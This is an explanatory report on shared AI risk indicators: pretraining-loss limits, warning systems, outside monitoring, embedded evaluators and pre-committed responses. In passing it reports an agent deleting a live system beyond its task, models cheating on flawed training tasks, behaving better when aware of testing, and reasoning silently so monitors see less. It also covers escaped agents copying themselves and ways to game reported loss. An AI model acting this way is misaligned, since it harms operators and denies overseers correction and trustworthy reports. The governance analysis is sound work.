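Keeping the text secret would be difficult too. If it became public, it could enter a model's training data, and the model would then predict it unusually well. Unlike on an ordinary benchmark, a company would also have a reason to want a poor result, because a low loss could force it to stop. It might remove similar material from its training data, so that the model did badly on the shared text but remained strong elsewhere. To prevent both problems, an outsider would have to keep the text secret and run it through the companies'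 raw pretrained models, which companies rarely let anyone else use.

### What the measure misses

On 4 December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures in reply to Pachocki and offered to collaborate on shared measures. He finds loss useful for forecasting but thinks it has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss is measured before reinforcement learning, which now produces much of a model's ability.

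He demonstrates this with OpenAI's models. Anthropic runs its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Most of the scores below come from Faisal's *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (2026).

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
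| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher. A common limit of 0.89 would have prevented OpenAI from building GPT-4.5 but allowed it to build o3, which is more capable. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also have the same loss, 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. Although a low loss indicates that a model is at least fairly capable, a model with a high loss is not necessarily weak.

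The table also shows why the measure is still useful. GPT-6.2 Astra has a much lower loss and a much higher score than the others, so a better pretrained model seems to make greater ability possible. A company that wanted to stay near the frontier probably could not ignore pretraining for long.

Kaplan also worries that companies would game the measure. Companies normally want good scores, but a company close to a limit would want its loss to look worse than it was. It could change how it ends pretraining, add other training goals, or put the test text in a format the model rarely sees. These changes need not make the finished product worse, and customers do not pay for a low pretraining loss. By contrast, a company that wanted a worse score on a capability index would have to weaken its product or lie about the results, which an auditor might discover.

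A company might be able to report a higher loss while giving up little of its model's ability. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.69, and the company mixes 10% random guesses into the model's predictions when it measures the loss. Each correct token then gets about 90% of its former probability, which adds −ln 0.9, or about 0.105, to the loss. The published figure rises to about 0.80, even though the model's first choice for each word is unchanged. An inspector would probably notice this crude trick, but the subtler methods Kaplan describes are harder to distinguish from ordinary research decisions.

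The example works because loss depends on a model's confidence as well as its accuracy. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a mathematical study from January 2026, finds that, for this reason, the more accurate of two models does not always have the lower perplexity.

Critics disagree about how bad the problem is. Zach Stein-Perlman, who created AI Lab Watch, thinks it would be easy to raise a model's perplexity with a trivial loss of useful ability. Davidmanheim accepts that a company could sabotage its own result, but thinks most other plausible measures would be easier to game. Kaplan's comparison with a capability index is more persuasive when the company sells the model it is testing, because a company that uses a model only for its own research could underperform on the index without losing customers.

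### Would a limit on pretraining push companies into something riskier?

If companies could not improve pretraining, Kaplan expects they would train smaller models much harder with reinforcement learning. Anthropic uses thousands of simulated tasks for this kind of training, and a scoring mistake in one of them can teach a model to cheat. The harder a company trains a model on a flawed task, the more it may strengthen the bad behaviour.

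机器之心 reports Kaplan's main evidence, an automated audit of four Claude models that were post-trained at about the same time. Lower scores mean less misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5, which had the weakest pretraining, scored 3.19, and Fable 5.2, which had the strongest, scored 2.67. Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10 and Opus 5.5 scored 2.79. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most aware of being tested, which may be why it behaved well. Four models from one company also cannot show what would happen if a company trained a small model far more heavily than Anthropic does now.

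OpenAI has the opposite concern, because its researchers have found that models with a lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. Kaplan concedes this and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning better than earlier models. He expects monitoring models to improve along with the models they watch, and he considers unrestrained reinforcement learning the greater danger. Whether he is right depends on how fast monitors improve compared with models' ability to reason silently, which the published evidence does not settle.

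Neither danger justifies limiting only one stage of training, since a company can shift its effort to the other stage. Pachocki's phrase "and other measurements" could cover both stages, although he has not said what those measurements are.

Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three kinds of measurement:

- a model's general ability after all its training, using something like the capabilities index
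- its ability to evade safety monitors in direct tests
- how much AI is speeding up AI research, and how far people remain involved

Based on the published scores, the first of these would restrict Anthropic before OpenAI. Anthropic's unreleased November model scored 186.3, ten points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, so Kaplan does not seem to have chosen a measure that favours his own company. The real gap may be smaller, because Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their publicly available configurations. Anthropic also had no index score for OpenAI's unreleased model.

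Kaplan's measures of a model's final ability are available only after the company has trained it, when someone could already steal or misuse it. Loss is available earlier, before reinforcement learning begins. A low loss might therefore trigger stricter security and monitoring during later training, and a high final score might prevent the company from using the model in its own research.

### Objections to any limit on capability

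Stein-Perlman objects to both approaches because companies would continue to improve their methods while they waited. If a company stopped at the limit for a year while its researchers found ways to train models twice as efficiently, it could jump well past the limit once it was lifted, and so could anyone who had stolen the methods. He would rather restrict computing power, which slows experiments as well as final training runs. His second choice is a delay before companies use new models. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly wants how much of the work AI does and how well people can monitor it to get as much attention as model performance.

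The condition for lifting the limit may be harder to agree on than the limit itself. Stein-Perlman doubts that anyone knows, or will soon know, how to obtain strong evidence that it is safe to continue. The UK AI Security Institute found that there is not yet a full replacement for monitoring written reasoning. Companies might wait years to reach a strict milestone, and each would gain from declaring it reached, while a vague milestone would let a company declare it reached whenever it wanted to train again. Pachocki's proposal would need someone other than the waiting company to decide whether the milestone had been reached.

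Nobody knows what level of loss is dangerous, either. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI development, remarked that no one had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A common limit would at least be visible to every company, but like any agreed limit, it would need a penalty for companies that cross it.

### The case for an imperfect shared measure

The usual alternative, counting training operations, is already becoming less useful. California's law on frontier AI and a similar one in New York identify the most powerful models by whether their training used more than 10²⁶ operations. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer. He thinks better methods might allow a company to stay at the frontier without passing that figure in a single training run. Since June, Anthropic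 has been asking for the threshold to be lowered to 10²⁵. A measure of prediction at least reflects improvements in method, which a count of operations leaves out.

Loss has other advantages. Models eventually score close to 100% on most benchmarks, which then cannot distinguish a strong model from a stronger one, whereas OpenAI's loss figures have continued to fall for four years. Falling loss can also reveal a general increase in ability before anyone has designed a test for the skill that turns out to be dangerous.

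Mowshowitz argues that companies should publish their figures even if nobody can yet compare them, because the trend within each company is informative. Ajeya Cotra of METR also calls perplexity a natural measure to track and to use for limits. Following each company's own trend would avoid the tokeniser problem, but a limit based on it would not be neutral. If each company promised to reduce its present loss by no more than 5%, the leader would keep its lead, so the others would have good reason to refuse.

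Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the data also gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, which some models of AI races suggest could make them speed up. So far, the clearest public response has been more disclosure. On 30 November, Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain what was wrong with the measure, and complained that the company had not named a concrete alternative. Four days later, Kaplan published the figures, his objections and an alternative, and described this as responding to OpenAI in kind.

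This exchange is a small success for openly shared indicators. One company's publication led a rival to reveal something it had kept secret for years, and no authority ordered either disclosure. But revealing a number is much easier than delaying a model, as companies' responses to transparency scores also suggest.

### What the companies have committed to

By early December, OpenAI and Anthropic had each slowed some of their work, but neither had promised to stop at a particular loss or capability score.

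| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Slowdowns | Paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August, and its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October | Delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027 |
| New rules | No live internet access during frontier training, and a review before staff or customers can use a model | A 14-day wait before a new model can help build its successors |
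| Position on a common limit | Proposes one, without a number or date | Wants several measures and offers to collaborate |

In an essay on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, supported evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that companies would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI has not said what it would do if other companies refused.

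*Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model by Six Weeks* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. The company alone decides what counts as enough progress. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) describes the 14-day rule, which Amodei wants other companies to adopt. The rule is easier to check than a limit on loss, since an evaluator with access to company records could compare the date training ended with the date researchers started using the model. It also restrains the company less, because older models can do the same research in the meantime.

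Both companies have agreed to let independent evaluators work inside them, and these evaluators could eventually confirm such dates and figures. The White House Accord sets no common limit, but Altman has suggested that discussing perplexity could advance its goals.

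## Who could run the indicators and tie them to action

Pachocki's common limit would need an outside referee, and other shared indicators need someone to maintain them. They also need actors who commit to a response before a bad reading, because afterwards each actor will have a reason to delay.

### Six possible maintainers

| Maintainer | What it can see | Who pays | Whom it might protect | Who would probably trust it |
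|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company | All its own logs and unreleased models | The company | Itself | Some of its customers |
| An industry body | Whatever its members share | Its members | Its members as a group | The members, and some governments |
| An independent evaluator | Whatever a company opens to it | Donors or the companies | Companies that control its access | Many Western researchers |
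| A government institute | Models that companies submit, and perhaps secret intelligence | Taxpayers | The government and national companies | Its own government and allies |
| An international body | Whatever states pass on | Member states | Its largest funders | Potentially China as well as the West |
| A network using public sources | Traces that anyone can find | Mostly foundations | Its donors' priorities | Anyone who can check the evidence |

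Organizations with more access to AI companies' data tend to be less independent of those companies. A company knows most about its own models, but rivals will doubt its figures. An industry body could combine several companies' data and notice weaknesses they share, but those companies would pay its staff. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that four American companies founded in 2023, and a Chinese developer would have little reason to accept its conclusions.

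Government institutes have more authority, but not always more access. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the UK AI Security Institute was the only independent body that had won enough trust to test models before release. The institute still relies on goodwill because it cannot compel companies to cooperate or pause. Politics can also change what an institute measures. The US government reorganised its own institute in 2025, and the institute's evaluations now concentrate on cyber, biological and chemical risks (Mehta, 2026, *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*), which do not include loss of control.

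In Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026), a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposes a council of AI companies and security officials that would meet weekly. It would send an assessment to one White House official who could order tests or an emergency response. The plan would need no new agency or law and would put a named person in charge of acting. But the assessments would be classified, so hospitals, insurers and foreign companies could not act on them.

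China has much of what it needs to run its own indicators. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed safety commitments in December 2024. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI have since proposed "yellow lines" that give early warning and "red lines" that can lead to limits on a model's development or release. Their thresholds cover cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control, which European and American rules also address.

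The two countries could therefore measure their own models by a common method and exchange results, as bank supervisors match each other's capital buffers. Each would have to trust the other to report honestly. Americans can partly check China's results because they can download and test many leading Chinese models. The best American models are closed, so Chinese evaluators would need permission to test them as thoroughly. Neither side could check models that the other had not released.

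### Mehta's two-layer warning system

Mehta, a researcher at the MATS programme in Berkeley, designed a warning system for AI models that companies use internally, often before outsiders know the models exist. The design borrows from bank regulation and has one layer for reports and another for safety requirements.

In the first layer, company staff, outside testers and independent researchers report problems such as a dangerous ability, a security breach, a hidden flaw in a model's training, or a sign of loss of control, like an agent copying itself. A government coordinator ranks the reports by severity and sends each to a working group that already has a plan for that kind of danger. The group can isolate a network, revoke access or take an extreme case to the National Security Council. The loss-of-control group would be independent of the company that filed the report.

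Existing laws require some reports, but with different deadlines. Zhang and colleagues list deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure under the EU's code of practice, 72 hours for safety incidents in New York, and 24 hours in California when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The second layer turns three indicators into restrictions. Effective Compute-at-Risk estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

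ECAR = *C* × *A* × *R*.

Here *C* is the computing power used in training, *A* is the model's autonomy, and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* range from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Cumulative Red-Team Hours counts the time experts have spent attacking the model, giving less weight to hours from testers who work for the company or have limited access. The Alignment Robustness Score, also from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

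Mehta works through an invented model used by about 400 researchers at one company.

| Indicator | Result | Illustrative standard | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute-at-Risk | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier starts at 5 × 10²⁵ | Strictest tier |
| Red-Team Hours | 588 | At least 1,000 | Too little testing |
| Robustness Score | 0.62 | At least 0.75 | Behaviour too unstable |

The first result uses cautious values for autonomy and reach because the company disclosed only part of what the model could do. Training took 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Multiplying that by the evaluators' best guesses of 0.70 for autonomy and 0.15 for reach would give 3.15 × 10²⁵, below the strictest tier. But autonomy might be as high as 0.85 and reach as high as 0.25, and these upper figures put the model in the strictest tier. Using upper figures when disclosure is partial gives companies a reason to disclose more.

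Testing hours also carry more weight when testers have greater access. Testers spent 1,680 hours on the model, but 1,200 of those hours came from the company's own team and were weighted at only 30%. The model is 412 weighted hours short of the standard. A national institute with limited access to the model, whose hours are weighted at 40%, would need 1,030 hours to make up the shortfall. With full access, it would need 412.

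Because the model fails all three tests, it may send data only to approved destinations and loses its ability to change the company's software until an independent audit. The company cannot give it more users or tools, and outside evaluators must test it again.

The coordinator would also look for dangers that no company can see alone. A signal would fire if the same type of jailbreak (a trick that gets around a model's safeguards) worked on models from two or more companies within a reporting period, or if several companies crossed a declared danger threshold at about the same time. Companies often share cloud providers, training data and software tools, so one flaw can affect them all. A separate index would track how fast the whole industry was advancing. As with the credit-to-GDP gap, the coordinator would not have to follow the index but would have to explain its decisions publicly.

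A joint signal can arise by chance. If each of six companies independently has a 10% chance of crossing some threshold in a given quarter, at least two will cross in the same quarter about 11% of the time, or once every nine quarters. The jailbreak signal would probably fire far more often, because jailbreaks that work on one company's model often work on others. Without a severity level, the working groups would soon develop alarm fatigue.

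The autonomy scale is also flawed because it rates models relative to the most autonomous one. If a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as the previous leader, the invented model's autonomy factor halves. Its Compute-at-Risk falls to about 3.2 × 10²⁵, so it drops out of the strictest tier even though the model itself hasn't changed. A fixed scale would avoid this but would need regular revisions as models improve.

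Mehta expects companies to game the indicators, as banks have gamed their own estimates of risk. To counter this, Mehta proposes standard tables for scoring autonomy and reach, publication of both the company's score and the standard one, and audits with penalties for false reports. Nobody has tried the system, and every threshold in it is illustrative. Mehta also concedes that ratios and tiers might create false assurance, because AI lacks conditions that make bank rules work. For example, central banks can lend to a failing bank, but no one has an equivalent remedy for an AI system that has already spread.

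### Watching from outside

Bollinger and colleagues propose a monitoring network that needs no permission from AI companies. They interviewed 14 specialists in fields such as cybersecurity, nuclear non-proliferation and human rights investigations, and considered two kinds of danger. In one, an agent escapes and acquires resources. In the other, an agent with legitimate access gradually does more than its operators intended, which current systems can already do. In December 2025, an Amazon coding agent assigned to fix a routine bug deleted the live system to rebuild it, causing a 13-hour outage.

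Their plan starts with three kinds of evidence. Users often publish their conversations with AI systems, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, has already found hundreds of incidents in these. Public records of internet addresses and security certificates may reveal an agent that is copying itself to new servers. Analysts can also compare what an agent tells its operators with what it actually does. An agent doing far more than its task requires is a further clue. Round-the-clock activity is weaker evidence, because an agent can easily be told to work only during office hours.

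The specialists had most confidence in traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most powerful models as an indicator, since an escaped agent that relies on such a model must keep contacting one of them. But that traffic is visible to network operators and cloud companies, and mostly not to the public. Bollinger and colleagues rate the chance of detecting unexpected copying as low from public sources and high with regulatory access, and they think cloud companies are unlikely to share their data voluntarily. The network would also miss agents that run entirely on someone's own computer and most of what happens inside an AI company.

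Outside monitoring can still influence companies because, like governments that hide outbreaks, they have less reason to conceal a problem when others are more likely to discover it. A network open to universities, charities, governments and individuals would also be hard for any one of them to silence. ProMED, for example, kept reporting outbreaks when Canada's alerts stopped. The network would need strong security, though, because its records would attract spies and an AI agent could learn from its published methods what to avoid.

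The proposed budget is about $50 million over the first two or three years, mainly from foundations. AI companies could not contribute money, even through an intermediary, and the network would accept their computing power only under agreements that protected its findings. Its rules would cap the share from any one funder or region. The cap matters for trust in China because American and British donors dominate AI safety funding. It would also reduce the risk of a shutdown like that of FEWS NET. Enough donors elsewhere may be hard to find, but governments could jointly fill part of the gap.

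### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators need access from inside a company to see how it trains and supervises its models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of finished models could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has a stake in this argument because it is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, but the timing of the incident supports its case.

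In September, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and urged other companies to do the same. Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR had begun work (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The company can still require them to remove certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026).

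The access has already produced information that the public lacked. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in a private version, which METR read, the company put its central estimate just under two and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Both descriptions are accurate, but if a pre-agreed response had been set to start at two, the company's wording would have wrongly suggested a comfortable margin.

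*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to AI company employees, and it shares a building with some of those employees. Financial auditors would have to withdraw over some such ties. The correction about research speed is some evidence that METR will contradict Anthropic anyway. A harder objection to answer, also from Gyges, is that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. An evaluator that expects to lose access after a harsh report may soften the report without being asked.

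Money creates a similar problem. METR takes no payment for its assessments and reported in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Anthropic will pay its other embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic thinks pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture could survive losing one client, but it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it may not welcome findings that frighten those businesses.

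Each of the two companies expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. At $200 million a year, that is eight to twelve times the annual budget of the monitoring network that Bollinger and colleagues propose. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests having evaluators publicly confirm or refute a company's specific safety claims. This would help an indicator, because evaluators could check a claim such as "our breakout rate was below three in October."

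### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who will talk to them. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, in a dispute that partly concerned METR. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) reported on 2 October that the three might have shared material with an outside AI safety organisation.

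OpenAI commented publicly a week later. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes it as saying an investigation found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It did not say what the researchers had shared or which policies they had broken.

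The researchers give a different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him it dismissed him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident. He says that talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable. In their joint letter, the researchers say Balesni removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

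The public evidence does not show who is right. A company can have good reasons to punish an employee who sends secrets to even a trusted outsider, and METR's involvement does not show that every disclosure was authorised. But OpenAI's account is too general for anyone to check. The researchers fear that how the company communicated about the dismissals has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly, which could happen even if OpenAI acted properly. Staff who don't know what they are allowed to share will probably tell evaluators less.

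Companies could reduce the problem by agreeing in writing with evaluators on what employees may share and who decides in doubtful cases. If a company later wanted to dismiss someone for talking to evaluators, an outside panel could examine the evidence in confidence. That protection would make an indicator based on interviews or internal reports much more credible.

### Committing to a response in advance

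*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a registry of response plans prepared before an emergency. A public authority would describe possible emergencies, and AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what they would do, what threshold would trigger it and what resources they would use.

The registry could reveal conflicts between plans that would each work on their own. For example, a power company might plan to replace Company A's agents with Company B's after a serious warning, while Company B plans to disconnect its agents after the same warning. Filing plans also gives companies a reason to expect restraint from one another, which the two-company game showed they need.

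Mengesha thinks transparency alone may improve coordination considerably. That seems right when each actor would rather respond as long as the others do, but it is less convincing when ignoring a warning is profitable, because the students in Magdeburg mostly broke their pledges when the danger line was vague. Mengesha also suggests stronger incentives, including bonds that a company would lose if it failed to act on its declared trigger.

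The required size of a bond is easy to calculate. If *G* is what a company gains by ignoring a warning and *c* is the chance that it would then actually lose the money, the bond must be larger than

*G* / *c*.

In the prisoner's dilemma version of the two-company game, continuing was worth 1 point more than slowing down, whatever the rival did. A bond worth slightly over 1 point would therefore make slowing down the better choice if a company that continued were certain to forfeit it. Suppose a delay would cost a company $2 billion, and the company sees a 50% chance of winning a dispute over whether the indicator had crossed the threshold. The bond would then have to exceed $4 billion, because the company would expect to lose it only half the time. A clear indicator and a trusted maintainer make such a dispute harder to win, so a smaller bond is enough.

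Other devices spread the enforcement among people who already deal with AI companies.

| Device | What happens at the threshold | Who could enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement between companies | Each slows down if the others do | The other signatories, or a court if it is a contract | Competition law, and rivals that never signed |
| Customer contract | The supplier disconnects its agents or pays damages | The customer | Customers may prefer uninterrupted service |
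| Insurance or loan terms | Premiums rise, or the lender can demand repayment | The insurer or lender | Many may act at once and cause a panic |
| Purchasing rules | A public body stops buying from the company | The public body | It may depend on the product |
| Dormant agreement between states | States activate duties they negotiated earlier | Each government at home | Leaders may refuse to activate it |

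The most direct way to tie indicators to action is an agreement between companies, but rivals that jointly limit their output may break competition law, so they might need a government's approval before signing. Customers and lenders face fewer legal obstacles and can already write a published indicator into ordinary contracts, as AIG's counterparties did with its credit rating.

Insurance would turn a bad reading into a higher premium. Suppose a hospital has a 1% annual chance of a $50 million loss caused by its AI agents. Ignoring the insurer's costs and profit, insurance against that loss would cost $500,000 a year. If a worse reading doubled the estimated risk, the premium would rise to $1 million, and the hospital could avoid the increase by withdrawing the agents' permissions. This could work for ordinary accidents but not for a global catastrophe, because no insurer could pay the claims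 and the premium would not reflect most of the harm.

States can prepare agreements before they are willing to adopt them. Chatham House, a British foreign policy institute, gives the example of the 2016 Kigali Amendment, which added a group of powerful greenhouse gases to the Montreal Protocol. A draft had existed for years, so governments could move quickly once politics allowed it. For AI, negotiators could settle the main duties and the means of enforcement now, and agree on red lines that would trigger emergency protocols. Governments would still have to choose to sign the agreements or activate the protocols, and a draft treaty would not restrain anyone until they did.

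A government may also lack the means to carry out its own plan. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, rated 13 government abilities, such as containing a model or coordinating with other countries. Some loss-of-control scenarios required as many as 12 of the 13, with no substitute for any of them. The researchers treat this as a trial of the method, since they rated only a fifth of the abilities on their list and at most two people rated each. The results still suggest that a trigger should name the agency that will act and the legal power it will use.

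### A regulator under another name?

Many of these proposals still depend on the kind of authority they were supposed to do without. Mehta's coordinator is a government body, a public authority would run Mengesha's registry, and courts would enforce the contracts. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues go further by asking states to verify and enforce companies' own commitments, because companies publish different thresholds, outsiders cannot reliably tell whether a model has crossed one, and commercial pressure tends to override voluntary restraint.

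A private arrangement could protect developers less than an official regulator would. If the main insurers, cloud providers and customers all relied on one indicator, a bad reading could shut a small developer out of the market. A regulator would normally have to give reasons and allow an appeal, but companies acting under private contracts might do neither.

One argument for shared indicators is that measurement is useful before regulation exists and still necessary afterward. Bollinger and colleagues would limit their network to monitoring and leave the response to others, so the network could start without a new law. Mengesha argues that an imperfect arrangement now is better than a perfect one later, because institutions take time to learn. Any later regulator would need figures to base its rules on, and people outside its jurisdiction could act on the same figures.

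The reply is strongest when the maintainer only publishes the indicators. If the same body also sets the thresholds and imposes the restrictions, it is a regulator in practice and needs a regulator's safeguards, including a right of appeal. Mehta's system would begin as a voluntary pilot, but companies might be reluctant to join because it could later become law. A later government could also use the reports to spy on companies or punish those it disliked. Mehta therefore wants the pilot to start with legal limits on how officials use the data and an expiry date that only legislators can extend.
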